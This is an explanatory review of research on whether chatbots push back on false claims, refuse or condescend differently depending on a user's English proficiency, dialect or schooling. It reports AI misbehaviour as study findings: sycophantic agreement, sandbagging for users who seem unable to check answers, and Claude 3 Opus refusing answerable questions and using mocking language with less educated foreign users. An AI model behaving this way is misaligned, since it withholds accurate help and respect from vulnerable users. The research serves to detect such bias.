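# Do language models correct users less, or differently, depending on how well they write English?

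## Pushback, language proficiency and what counts as unequal treatment

People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on large language models, about medicine, law, money and school work. Many of these users write English as an additional language, write in a dialect or have had little schooling, and some of their messages contain mistakes. Researchers have begun to ask whether models handle a mistake the same way regardless of who makes it. Their research draws on work about sycophancy, roughly the habit of agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy, and about how well models serve people whose English differs from the standard variety taught in schools.

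A fluent writer might tell the model, "I've come down with flu, so I'm finishing the antibiotics left over from last winter. They should clear it up." A learner of English might write, "I have flu since two days. I take antibiotic what I have from last winter, it will cure me." Both make the same false claim, that antibiotics cure flu. Antibiotics fight bacteria, and flu comes from a virus, according to MedlinePlus, the patient-information site of the US National Library of Medicine. Taking antibiotics needlessly can cause nausea, diarrhoea or an allergic reaction, and it raises the risk of drug-resistant infections.

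Suppose the model tells the fluent writer, plainly and politely, that antibiotics will not help with flu. Its reply to the learner could be worse in four ways. It might wish the learner a quick recovery without addressing the claim. It might say that antibiotics are "not always the first choice" for flu, which only a reader who already suspects the claim is wrong would recognise as a correction. It might correct the claim in baby talk. Or it might give false information, such as that antibiotics work on flu if started early. These failures involve four different outcomes: whether the model corrects the claim, how directly it does so, in what tone, and whether what it says is true. The outcomes can vary independently. For example, a reply can be both blunt and courteous, or both hedged and patronising, so a study that measures only accuracy does not show the tone of the replies.

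### Pushback and affirmation

Pushback is any part of a reply that tells the user that a claim or plan of theirs is wrong or doubtful. Explicit refutation calls the claim false outright ("is false"). Indirect pushback hedges, qualifies or offers an alternative without calling the claim false ("is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification"). Affirmation praises the user's claim or confirms it, wholly or in part ("excellent and insightful", "validates your finding"). These distinctions and examples come from *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), which labels models' replies phrase by phrase. A single reply can contain all three, so one label for the whole reply loses much of this detail.

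Models sometimes correct a user's English, which is different from pushing back on what the user claims. After the line "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six models tested in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) preferred to continue with "I'm going to stay in my room" rather than "Imma stay in my room", though there was no false claim to correct. In the flu case, a model could fix the learner's grammar and leave the claim about antibiotics uncorrected, which is the opposite of what the learner needs.

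Whether a model refutes a false statement explicitly or pushes back indirectly affects what readers believe afterwards. *Haystack* asked 300 crowdworkers to rate the accuracy of a false statement before and after reading a model's reply to it. English speakers rated the statement inaccurate afterwards in 28.7% of cases when the reply contained only indirect pushback, and in 46.7% when it contained explicit refutation. Results for German speakers were similar, but for Chinese speakers, only replies that affirmed first and then pushed back indirectly shifted ratings significantly in the right direction. Indirect pushback is therefore not weaker for every audience. The experiment did not compare native readers of English with learners, so it does not show whether learners miss indirect pushback more often.

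A model can also withhold an answer from some users that it gives to others who ask the same question. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) placed short user biographies before multiple-choice questions and found many such cases with Claude Opus, a model of that year. In one refusal, the model told the user that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village", though it could answer the question for others. A refusal is neither true nor false, so the researchers scored refusals separately from right and wrong answers. Counting them as errors would have conflated refusing to answer with giving false information.

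### What researchers mean by sycophancy

In this report, sycophancy means agreeing with, flattering or sparing a user at the expense of accuracy or candour. That is a broad use of a word with several competing meanings. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work with a narrow one, which has the advantage that one can write it down:

$$S(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\big]$$

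Here π is the model, x is a message that conveys a false belief, y is a reply, and A measures how strongly the reply endorses that belief, from 0 to 1. S is the average endorsement. The definition excludes agreement that results from the model's own factual errors. If a model would say that antibiotics cure flu even to someone who had expressed no view, its agreement with a learner who believes this does not count as sycophancy. Unequal treatment would be a difference between S for learners' messages and S for fluent writers' messages with the same content, so a model could be highly sycophantic and still treat both groups equally.

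Other researchers count many more behaviours as sycophancy. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* and found the term applied to agreement with false claims, excessive praise and withholding corrective feedback. They sorted these behaviours by what the model defers to and whether it does so openly. Each cell in the table gives the number of papers, and one paper can appear in several cells.

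| What the model defers to | Openly | Through tone, framing or omission |
|---|---|---|
| A factual claim | Sides with the user's error against a correct answer (44) | Carries on without correcting the error (11) |
| An opinion | Adopts or endorses it (30) | Selects evidence or hedges in its favour (16) |
| The user's abilities or character | Praises or flatters (12) | Lowers standards or adapts feedback to assumed ability (1) |
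| The user's emotions | Validates them, warranted or not (11) | Avoids feedback that might cause discomfort (5) |

This literature offers little direct evidence on models that go easy on learners because they assume limited ability, since that behavior belongs in the cell with only one paper. Results from one cell also do not carry over to another. Ye and colleagues point out that Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model on a benchmark that tests whether models give way to factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic on one that measures validation and indirectness in personal advice.

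Experts also disagree about which borderline behaviours are sycophantic. The same researchers asked 106 experts to rate behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Dropping a correct answer after the user objects averaged +2.13. Omitting feedback that could hurt the user's feelings averaged only +0.39, with ratings spread widely on both sides of zero. Giving simpler replies to users who seem less educated averaged −0.56, so on balance the experts did not consider it sycophantic. That judgement seems right for the flu example, where short sentences and common words may be just what the learner needs, as long as the simpler reply still makes the correction. A difference between two replies is worth examining, and it may count as unequal treatment when one user is corrected less often or less clearly, addressed less respectfully, or given less truthful information.

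### Four traits that studies often merge

Language proficiency is how well a person commands a language, here mostly written English. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) object in *Lost in Translation* that earlier studies of prompts treated fluency as a single property. They divide it using a rubric that teachers of English as a second language have used since 1981, which scores content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (such as spelling and punctuation), each on its own four-level scale. A learner who misspells many words can therefore still score well on organisation.

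Speaking a dialect is different from having limited proficiency. A dialect is a variety of a language with its own regular grammar and vocabulary, and someone who grew up speaking one is fully fluent. African American English is the dialect that language model researchers have studied most closely. Linguists have treated it as a rule-governed system since William Labov's work of 1972, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026). In "he be walking to school", the uninflected *be* marks a habit, so the sentence means that he regularly walks to school. A reader who takes it for a botched "he is walking to school" misses that meaning. Leaving out *to be*, as in "She fun", also follows a pattern. The dialect doesn't show in every sentence. In the same study, 37 of 100 short stretches of conversation from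 interviews with speakers of African American English contained none of the five grammatical features the researchers looked for.

Education is also separate from English proficiency. A learner whose English is full of errors may be more educated than a native speaker. Poole-Dayan and colleagues varied education, English proficiency and country of origin, and for one comparison they adapted the biographies of real PhD students. Foreign origin made much less difference to the models' accuracy when the user was highly educated. If they had tested only foreign users with little schooling, they could easily have attributed the whole drop in accuracy to nationality.

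The fourth trait, the language of the conversation, describes the conversation more than the person. *Pushback in a Haystack* compared models' replies in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba, and found more indirect pushback in Hindi and Yoruba than in the other languages. This is weak evidence about how a chatbot treats a Yoruba speaker who writes in English. The model may have had little Yoruba text to learn from, but it has plenty of English text. The speaker is presumably fluent in Yoruba and may have a limited English vocabulary.

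Studies merge these traits for understandable reasons. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025), for instance, groups non-native speakers with speakers of African American and Chicano English because all of them may write in ways that fall outside standard American English. This grouping is reasonable for testing whether a model can parse a sentence. But it could obscure whether the model condescends to some of these writers, since it might associate a learner's errors with foreignness and a dialect with something else.

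People also conflate proficiency in English with education. Studies of human listeners reviewed by Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that native English speakers tend to perceive non-native speakers as less educated, less competent and less trustworthy, whether or not they are. A model has no more information than a listener, and usually less. It has only stated cues, such as a profile that describes the user, or written cues in the user's own wording. If it has learned the same habit, a missing article may serve as a cue about the user's schooling as well as their English.

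### Where a difference could enter

Developers shape what a model learns in two main stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. In pre-training, they run the model through a huge amount of text and other material, adjusting its internal connections when it makes mistakes, until it learns the patterns in the data. In post-training, they refine the model. One central method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare replies, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which replies they prefer, and developers adjust the chatbot towards replies that score well. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, developers now also train on synthetic examples that they generate from written specifications of good behaviour, though human feedback remains central.

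Each stage of training could lead to unequal treatment. Second-language and dialect writing is probably underrepresented in pre-training text, so a model may understand it less well. Human feedback may teach deference, because if raters like replies that agree with them, the reward model learns to score agreement highly. Shapira and colleagues prove that optimising a model slightly for such a reward increases its agreement with false beliefs whenever agreeing replies earn more reward, on average, than correcting ones. Their result concerns users in general and does not by itself imply that learners of English get more deference than other users.

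### Less correction, more correction, or worse answers

The first of three competing expectations is that a model corrects learners less, to spare their feelings. Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, asked four models for feedback on 600 essays by eighth-grade pupils, changing only what the prompt said about the pupil. When the prompt specified the pupil's race, language or disability, the feedback often contained more praise and less substantive criticism of the same essay, a pattern that education researchers had already documented in human teachers. This evidence is suggestive but somewhat indirect, because the models are now old and were playing a teacher, whose job includes encouragement. A weak argument in an essay is also a less clear-cut error than a false statement about flu.

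A model might instead correct learners more, because they seem to lack authority. *Pushback in a Haystack* provides some support for this. Models challenged a false statement less when the user credited it to a textbook than when the user credited it to a friend, and among replies that pushed back, students may have received explicit refutation more often than professors. The textbook comparison is cleaner, because the student and the professor also asked for different things (study resources and academic papers). None of these users wrote like a learner, so extending the results from novices to people with poor English is an inference. Extra correction also may not be harmful, and for the flu claim it would be a benefit. It would be harmful if the model also challenged learners' true statements, which a test made up only of false claims cannot detect.

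A model might also answer worse because it misreads the message. Zhou and colleagues had a model translate real Chinese prompts into English at controlled levels of fluency, then collected replies from 34 models. Reply quality rose by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale for each one-point rise on a dimension of fluency that they kept in the analysis. These effects are modest but could add up for a writer who is weak on several dimensions. The prompts imitate learners' English rather than coming from learners, and all of them concern writing tasks, where "quality" covers far more than truth. One of the rubric's dimensions, content, measures how fully the writer develops an idea, so some of the apparent penalty for poor English may come from giving the model less to work with. Human raters found that the translations mostly kept the original meaning (4.13 out of 5 on average), which reduces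 that concern but doesn't remove it.

All three could be true at once. A model could correct learners less on some topics and talk down to them on others, and an average over all topics could show no difference.

### Who can check the answer

The same wrong answer harms some people more than others. A reader with medical training will probably notice bad advice about antibiotics, and many fluent readers could look it up in a minute. Poole-Dayan and colleagues argue that if errors fall mainly on people with less schooling and weaker English, the misinformation reaches those least able to recognise it, who may also rely on the tool most. The argument is strongest for people with both traits, and the researchers also measured the largest drop in accuracy for this group. It is weaker for a chemist with poor English, who can check a claim in another language and may be more likely to be harmed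 by a condescending tone or a withheld answer.

Their other concern is that chatbots can now store facts about a user and carry them into later conversations. If a learner once mentions leaving school early, and the model treats that as a reason to simplify, hedge or refuse, the learner could get altered answers for months without seeing what other users receive.

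## Showing the model a user's language background

To test whether a chatbot corrects learners of English less often, researchers must first choose a cue that indicates the user is a learner. They usually write pairs of prompts that have the same content and differ only in this cue. If the replies differ consistently over many pairs, the cue is probably the reason. However, it is hard to find a cue that changes only one thing.

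The two flu messages quoted earlier would make a poor pair. The learner's message adds a detail ("since two days") and sounds more confident, because "it will cure me" is a stronger claim than "they should clear it up". If a model corrected the learner more bluntly, that confidence might be the cause. A better base message is "I've been taking the antibiotics left over from last winter for my flu. They should clear it up." The table shows six kinds of cue that can be added to it.

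| Cue | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Short biography | "The user left school at fourteen, moved here two years ago and is learning English", then the base message |
| Remembered fact | A stored note, "User is learning English", then the base message |
| Name | A stored note, "User's name is Haruto", then the base message |
| Rewritten prompt | With learner errors: "I've been taking antibiotic left over from last winter for my flu. They should clear it up." In African American English: "I been taking the antibiotics left over from last winter for my flu. They should clear it up." |
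| Earlier conversation | A real learner's past exchange with a chatbot about train tickets, then the base message |
| Real learner text | Whatever a learner writes after a researcher describes the situation |

### Cues that describe the user

A short biography gives the tester the most control, because the message stays identical while the tester changes schooling, English proficiency and nationality one at a time, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues did. It is also the least natural method, since few people introduce themselves before asking a question. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) suggests that explicit descriptions may trigger stereotypes more readily than subtler signals do, because training text may tie them more directly to characteristics of the group. The biography also describes someone who is still learning English, which doesn't match the fluent message that follows.

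Chatbots now store notes about their users, so giving a model such a note is closer to real use. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* by placing a memory note such as "User is a Black male" before the question.

The effect of such a fact depends on where it appears and how explicitly it is stated. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) signalled a user's age, gender or race to seven models in six ways, and looked for differences between groups in 24 combinations of task and trait. Cues had more effect in the user's own message than in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a user normally doesn't see. An explicit statement in the user's message had the most effect, producing significant differences in 20 of the 24 combinations,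 while a name in the system prompt had the least, producing them in only one. The researchers suspect that models treat a self-description as a request for a personalised answer. If so, tests with explicit labels overstate the differences that ordinary users experience.

The wording of a label can matter even more. In *Native Design Bias*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024) told five models to respond as if they were interacting with a native or a non-native speaker, and sometimes the label was false. Without a label, Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy on questions with objective answers was 0.87 for both native and non-native speakers. With the non-native label, it fell to 0.63 for both groups. Non-native speakers falsely labelled as native still got 0.87. The drop therefore came from the label and had little to do with the users' English. Part of it may also be an artefact of scoring, because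 Sonnet answered several questions in languages such as Spanish, French or Indonesian, and the researchers counted an answer only if it followed the instructions or a program could read it. The label was also phrased as an instruction to "respond as if", which invites the model to change its answer in a way that simply stating the user's background does not.

A user's name can suggest their language background without changing the message, and models often receive it through the user's account. But it is a weak signal. When Tonneau and colleagues asked models to guess the race of users with names typical of Black Americans, Meta's LLaMA-3.1 8B answered "Black" 5% to 11% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so 9% to 36% of the time, depending on the list of names. Names also hint at social class. They are presumably an even weaker cue for English proficiency, because a user named Haruto could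 live in Japan or the United States. If a test with names finds no difference, the model may not have connected the name with any level of English.

### Cues in the writing itself

Rewriting a prompt in learner English or a dialect puts the cue in the wording, where it would appear in a real user's message. The tester still controls the content if the rewriting preserves it. But rewriting may also make the request less formal or harder to parse, and a model could react to either change without inferring anything about the user.

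Showing the model an earlier conversation avoids this because the test message stays unchanged. Weeber and colleagues consider it the most natural of their cues, since any user past the first message has some history. But it also adds a lot of other material. In the study by Tonneau and colleagues, who borrowed the method from Kearney and colleagues, adding a real conversation lengthened the average prompt from 42 words to 182 or 288, depending on the dataset. The added text was also more positive and more polite, partly because it included the chatbot's own replies. If those replies were very encouraging, the model might continue in the same tone regardless of who the user was.

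Researchers who use text that learners really wrote don't have to show that its errors are realistic. Reusens and colleagues collected 12,519 prompts from 124 native and non-native speakers. Each participant saw a task and the desired answer, and wrote the missing part of the prompt. Participants given the same task could still write different things. Asked for a paraphrase, native speakers often reworded the sentence freely, while non-native speakers mostly kept its structure and swapped in synonyms, so the models were responding to different content as well as different English. Most participants also rated their own English at C1 or C2, the top two of six levels on the common European scale, so the study mostly leaves out the people most likely to write broken sentences. To test the flu claim this way, a researcher would want many writers at several levels, and would have to set aside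 messages in which the writer had softened the claim or already doubted it.

### Checking a rewritten prompt

A language model usually does the rewriting, and it can produce thousands of pairs. The most basic check is whether the new version still means the same thing. *Trans-EnV* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) turns test questions into 18 dialects and 20 kinds of learner English (ten first languages at two levels of proficiency), introducing one feature at a time. For each feature, such as a singular noun where standard English needs a plural, one model checks whether the sentence has a suitable place for it and, if so, makes the change. A second model then compares the result with the original and rejects it if the meaning has changed.

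The system can still make a prompt hard to understand or change its meaning. In one published example, "Joe has twice as many cars as Robert" becomes "Joe has twice many car Robert" after two steps. People who reviewed a sample of the changes that the second model had accepted judged that about 84% preserved the meaning. A prompt that goes through several changes has more chances to lose its meaning.

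On WinoGrande, a set of two-choice questions that depend on small details of wording, all seven models averaged below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing when the questions were rewritten in basic learner English. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, fell from 83.7% to 39.4%. Lee and colleagues interpret the drops across their tests as a weakness of the models, but scores below chance are another warning sign. They suggest that something else went wrong too, perhaps that the rewriting removed the detail on which the answer depended. Removing "for" from the flu message could cause the same problem. The message then mentions antibiotics "left over from last winter my flu", and a model might reasonably conclude that the flu was last winter.

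The errors should also be ones that learners make. Learners' mistakes are systematic, as *BLiSS 1.0* (2025) stresses, and many come from the first language. Japanese has no articles, so Japanese learners tend to write sentences like "I went to library", an example from *Dango* (Matta, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Lee and colleagues took their error patterns from collections of learner essays, sorted by first language and level.

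A quicker method is to ask a model to write like a learner. *Can LLMs Simulate L2-English Dialogue?* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that models reproduce some patterns typical of speakers of particular first languages, such as trouble with tense among speakers of Japanese, Korean and Mandarin. How well they do this varies by model. Matta and colleagues compared model-written learner English with real essays by Japanese learners and found that GPT-4o made too many errors, while the newer GPT-5.5 came close. On a measure where 0 means identical error rates, GPT-4o scored 0.53 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.19. A test built on GPT-4o's imitation could exaggerate any penalty for learners, because its simulated learners make more errors than real ones.

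A dialect rewrite needs review by someone who speaks the dialect. Tonneau and colleagues used a small model, GPT-5 nano, to translate prompts into African American English. The translated prompts were all combinations of 546 phrases, so a native speaker could check every phrase for meaning, naturalness and stereotyped content, and corrected two. This is more thorough than checking a sample, but one person's review can't show whether other speakers would agree. The translations also replaced some place names with nicknames, such as "Chi-Town" for Chicago, which makes a question about salaries or employment law more casual as well as more dialectal.

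The last check is a control with random typos. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025) gave models translation instructions with several kinds of generated errors. Some imitated documented spelling mistakes, some imitated beginners' phrasing, and a control swapped characters at random. The researchers compared versions that departed equally far from the original. More random swaps generally led to worse translations. The correlation between translation quality and the prompt's similarity to the original was 0.77 for random swaps, 0.49 for realistic misspellings and only 0.18 for beginners' phrasing.

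A typo control for the flu claim might read "I've been takinf the antibiotics left ovet from last winter for my flu." Suppose a model pushes back less on the learner version than on the base message. If it pushes back equally little on the typo version, it is probably reacting to messy text in general. If it pushes back on the typo version as much as on the base message, learner errors have an effect of their own. Random typos are a less suitable control for dialect, because dialect is not damaged text, so casual standard English would probably be better.

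### Do different cues lead to the same conclusion?

A researcher who uses one cue usually hopes to learn how a model treats a group of people. This requires construct validity, meaning that the test measures what it is said to measure. Tonneau and colleagues examined construct validity for race and gender cues. If names, dialect and explicit labels all measure how a model treats Black users, they should lead to similar findings.

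The researchers asked the models for three kinds of advice: whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what starting salary to ask for, and whether an employer or someone else is breaking the law. They chose questions whose right answer doesn't depend on the user's race or gender, and the models had to answer with yes, no or a number. From 501 initial prompts, the researchers generated 14,440, then combined these with the cues to make 14.8 million. The models were LLaMA-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 was a leading model at the time, but they ran it with its reasoning switched off.

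The researchers used four types of cue. They took names from three published lists and put them in a memory note. Explicit labels, in 23 wordings, also appeared in a memory note. Earlier conversations came from two collections of real exchanges with American users. The dialect cue, which the researchers used only for race, was the African American English translation.

For each prompt, they calculated how far a cue moved the answer:

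$$d_i^{(c,g)}=\bar{y}_i^{(c,g)}-\bar{y}_i^{(0)}$$

Here *i* is the prompt, *c* the cue, *g* the group that the cue signals, and ȳ the average answer, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. The last term is the average answer to the same prompt without a cue, and the result is a response shift. Each cue produces a list of shifts, one for each prompt, and the researchers correlated these lists.

A correlation of 1 between two cues means that their effects follow the same pattern across questions, but the effects can still differ in size. Suppose a name makes a model recommend a doctor 10 percentage points more often for a cough, no more often for a rash and 5 points less often for a headache. If a dialect rewrite shifts the same answers by 20, 0 and −10 points, the correlation is 1, although the effect is twice as large. The correlation is also 1 if the rewrite shifts them by 15, 5 and 0 points,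 which is 5 points higher for each question. A high correlation between Black and White users therefore doesn't prove that the model treats them equally.

| Lists of shifts compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same group, two different lists of names | 0.99 |
| Same group, two different collections of conversations | 0.92 |
| Same group, names and explicit labels | 0.84 |
| Same group, earlier conversations and other cues | 0.70 |
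| Same group, dialect and other cues | 0.49 |
| Same group, across different types of cue | 0.66 |
| Black and White users, same type of cue | 0.98 |

The most striking result is in the last two rows, where changing the type of cue altered the pattern of answers much more than changing the race it signalled. The pattern for dialect differed most, though some of that difference may be noise. For each prompt, the researchers could average over 100 names per race from each list, but they had only one dialect version, and noisier estimates correlate less. Noise is a poorer explanation for the 0.70 correlation for earlier conversations, which they also averaged over many versions.

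To measure unequal treatment directly, Tonneau and colleagues divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users, for each cue in nine combinations of task and model. In eight of the nine, at least two cues gave gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The gaps were mostly small. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, the ratio ranged from 0.959 to 1.024 depending on the cue, which means Black users got the answer "yes" from about 4% less often to about 2% more often than White users.

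When the true gap between groups is that small, a cue's other effects can reverse it. Cues differ in how clearly they signal race. When asked to guess, LLaMA-3.1 identified 99.4% of the explicitly labelled Black users, 14.5% of those who wrote in dialect and fewer than 2% of those with an earlier conversation. Cues also change the text. Earlier conversations raised its reading level by about five school grades, and dialect lowered it slightly. OLMo2 never guessed that a dialect writer was Black, yet dialect produced larger gaps between the groups in OLMo2 than in either of the other two models. The form of the sentences can therefore change the answers even when the model infers nothing about race. The comparisons differ too, because Black names were compared with White names, while dialect prompts were compared with standard English prompts that had no cue.

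To estimate how often a single cue would mislead, the researchers compared each cue with the direction on which most cues agreed. Individual cues departed from that direction in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. These percentages are only as reliable as the majority direction. Names supplied three of the sources and tended to agree with one another, so they heavily influenced the majority. Dialect disagreed with the majority in six of the nine combinations for race, but it may have picked up something that names miss.

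Weeber and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with more models, although their cues correlated at 0.91 to 0.96. The higher figures are consistent with that conclusion because they correlated the answers themselves and not the shifts, and questions that get a "yes" almost regardless of the cue push the correlation up. Real conversation histories produced significant differences between groups in nine of their 24 combinations, and another cue produced exactly the same differences in only two of those nine.

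### Choosing cues for a test of language background

Tonneau and colleagues studied race and gender in the United States, so their results don't show how closely different cues for proficiency agree. Pushback and tone also can't be measured from one-word answers. But the reasons for the disagreement between cues seem to apply to proficiency too, because a memory note about someone's English and a missing article also differ in how clearly they identify a learner and in what else they change. The results from Claude 3 Sonnet also suggest this, since its accuracy was equal for the two groups' own writing but very unequal once a label was present.

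In a test about race, dialect stands in for the group, so any effect of sentence form or reading level is a confound, whereas in a test about proficiency, the form of the writing is much of what the tester wants to study. A tester should count its effect when asking whether people with poor English get worse answers, but needs to separate it out, with help from the typo control, when asking whether a model condescends to learners.

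Using several cues and reporting each one separately is safest. Tonneau and colleagues recommend giving the range across cues rather than a single pooled value, and choosing cues that people really produce. For the flu claim, a tester might use a remembered fact, a learner rewrite that has passed the checks, and messages from real learners, and report how often the model corrects the claim under each. If corrections become rarer only with the remembered fact, a learner could avoid the problem by switching memory off, but this wouldn't help if they become rarer only with learner errors.

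## Accuracy and refusals when the user's background is stated

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues tested whether models underperform when a user seems unable to check their answers, which they called sandbagging. They placed a biography of a "very educated" or a "very uneducated" user before questions from TruthfulQA, a set that targets common misconceptions. The models answered less accurately for the uneducated users, possibly because of training on human ratings.

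This result is now mostly of historical interest. The public had no access to the models. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also point out that the team reported no scores for questions without a biography. It is therefore unclear whether the uneducated biography lowered accuracy or the educated one raised it.

A later attempt to reproduce the effect failed. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, gave six models 750 reasoning tasks with similar biographies. One user was Dr. Linda Johnson, a molecular biologist with a Stanford degree, and another was Leroy Jackson of Memphis, who left school after third grade and preferred barbecue and blues. Accuracy fell by about 1% on average with either kind of biography, and the two kinds did not differ significantly. But the tasks also differed from the earlier ones. For example,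 one asked which of several states comes first alphabetically, a question about which there is no popular misconception. With 750 tasks, the study could also easily have missed a drop of three or four percentage points in any single model.

### Varying schooling, English and country

Poole-Dayan and colleagues ran the fullest test of stated backgrounds. They put 817 questions from TruthfulQA and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions, to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the much smaller Llama 3 8B. Each question followed a first-person biography, except in a control with no biography. The researchers used a system prompt to tell the models to answer only with one of the multiple-choice options, and they ran every test four times.

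Their cleanest comparison uses four biographies, one for each combination of two education levels and two countries. The two users from each country have the same hobbies and interests, and their biographies are worded very similarly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | No biography | US, high education | Iran, high education | US, low education | Iran, low education |
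|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |

Claude's accuracy dropped more for users who were both less educated and Iranian than the separate effects of the two traits would suggest. On SciQ, accuracy was 2.4 points lower for the less educated American than for the educated American, and 0.7 points higher for the educated Iranian. Added together, these effects would have lowered accuracy for the less educated Iranian by less than two points, but it fell by 24.8 points. On TruthfulQA, it fell by 10.3 points.

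The other two models don't show this pattern. GPT-4 hardly reacted to any of the four biographies. Llama's accuracy on SciQ fell with all of them, and it did worse for the highly educated American than for the less educated one. On TruthfulQA, most of the biographies raised its accuracy. For Llama, having a biography at all seems to have mattered more than the schooling it described. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) found something similar with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which consistently scored lower on a general knowledge test with simulated user profiles or chat histories than without them. Comparing two biographies is therefore safer than comparing one biography with none.

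Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tested the models with biographies of men and women from the United States, Iran and China. The highly educated users' biographies were adapted from those of real PhD students, and the less educated users' biographies were written by a model and then edited. For highly educated users, only Claude's performance varied much by country, and it was worst for Iranians. For less educated users, Claude scored about 92% on SciQ for Americans, 83% to 85% for Chinese users and 80% for Iranians. GPT-4 lost two or three points on SciQ for less educated users from all three countries, and Llama lost 12 to 15.

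These scores depend heavily on the particular biography. Claude scored 69.3% on SciQ for the less educated Iranian in the table, but about 80% for the two in this second experiment. Llama scored 67.4% for one highly educated American and about 90% for two others. The researchers' significance tests show that a biography changed the answers across many questions, but not that another biography of the same kind of person would do the same, and the study has only a few biographies for each group.

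To test the effect of English proficiency, the researchers used four more biographies, of native and non-native speakers with high or low education. All three models were significantly less accurate on TruthfulQA for the non-native speakers than with no biography. On SciQ, Llama and Claude were also less accurate, at a looser significance threshold (p < 0.1). The user with both little schooling and poor English got the least accurate answers. MIT News' *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users*, the university's own article on the research, describes significant drops "across all three models and both datasets". This overstates the results, because GPT-4's drops on SciQ in this experiment were not significant.

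### Wrong answers and withheld answers

Accuracy here is the share of all questions that a model answered correctly, so a refusal lowers it as much as a wrong answer does. This matters most for Claude, which refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. It refused 3.01% of questions from less educated Americans and 3.77% from highly educated foreigners, so neither trait alone made much difference. GPT-4 and Llama refused fewer than 2% of questions from every group.

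Averaging Claude's published scores over both tests and subtracting its refusals gives a rough estimate of how often it answered incorrectly. The figures are rounded percentages of all questions.

| User | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 87 | 4 | 10 |
| American, highly educated | 87 | 3 | 10 |
| Foreign, highly educated | 86 | 4 | 10 |
| American, less educated | 83 | 3 | 14 |
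| Foreign, less educated | 76 | 11 | 13 |

By this estimate, Claude gave false answers about equally often to less educated Americans and less educated foreigners, and somewhat less often to everyone else. Of these two groups, the foreigners got fewer correct answers, almost entirely because Claude refused to answer them more often. The split between false answers and refusals could be off by a few points, because the refusal rates cover all the biographies while the "correct" column leaves out the four English-proficiency biographies, whose scores the paper gives only in a chart.

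Claude refused some questions that it could answer correctly. When a less educated foreign user asked on what day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, Claude replied that the question was unrelated to topics such as fishing and folk music, and suggested asking a doctor. It answered correctly for the other users and when there was no biography. It also refused to discuss subjects including nuclear power, anatomy, drugs and the 9/11 attacks with some less educated users from Iran or Russia. A refusal like this would avoid confirming the mistake in the flu claim, but the user would probably keep taking the antibiotics.

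Poole-Dayan and colleagues also report that Claude used condescending, patronising or mocking language with less educated users 43.74% of the time, and with highly educated users less than 1% of the time. The researchers introduce the 43.74% figure in their analysis of refusals, and MIT News also describes it as a share of refusals, so it doesn't mean that almost half of all Claude's replies were condescending. Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users. If the 43.74% rate also applied to them, about 5% of their questions drew a condescending refusal.

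Even so, it isn't entirely clear which responses the percentage is based on, because some of the published examples of condescension answer the question. One reads, "A bar graph, Alexei. Bar graph is right answer." The researchers may have counted answers like this one as well as refusals, or they may have examined only refusals, in which case the percentage misses condescending answers.

### What else the biographies could have changed

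Alexei, the less educated learner of English, comes from a small Russian village, fishes, repairs old cars and says, "I speak English but not fancy, yes?" His American counterpart, Jimmy, "didn't get much schoolin'" and whittles wood. Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write both biographies, requesting someone "very uneducated" and, for Alexei, adding "and speaks poor English". They acknowledge that the biographies are caricatures and that this "may exaggerate results". The biographies also combine stated background with writing style, since Alexei describes his poor English in broken English. A stored note such as "User is learning English" might have a much smaller effect.

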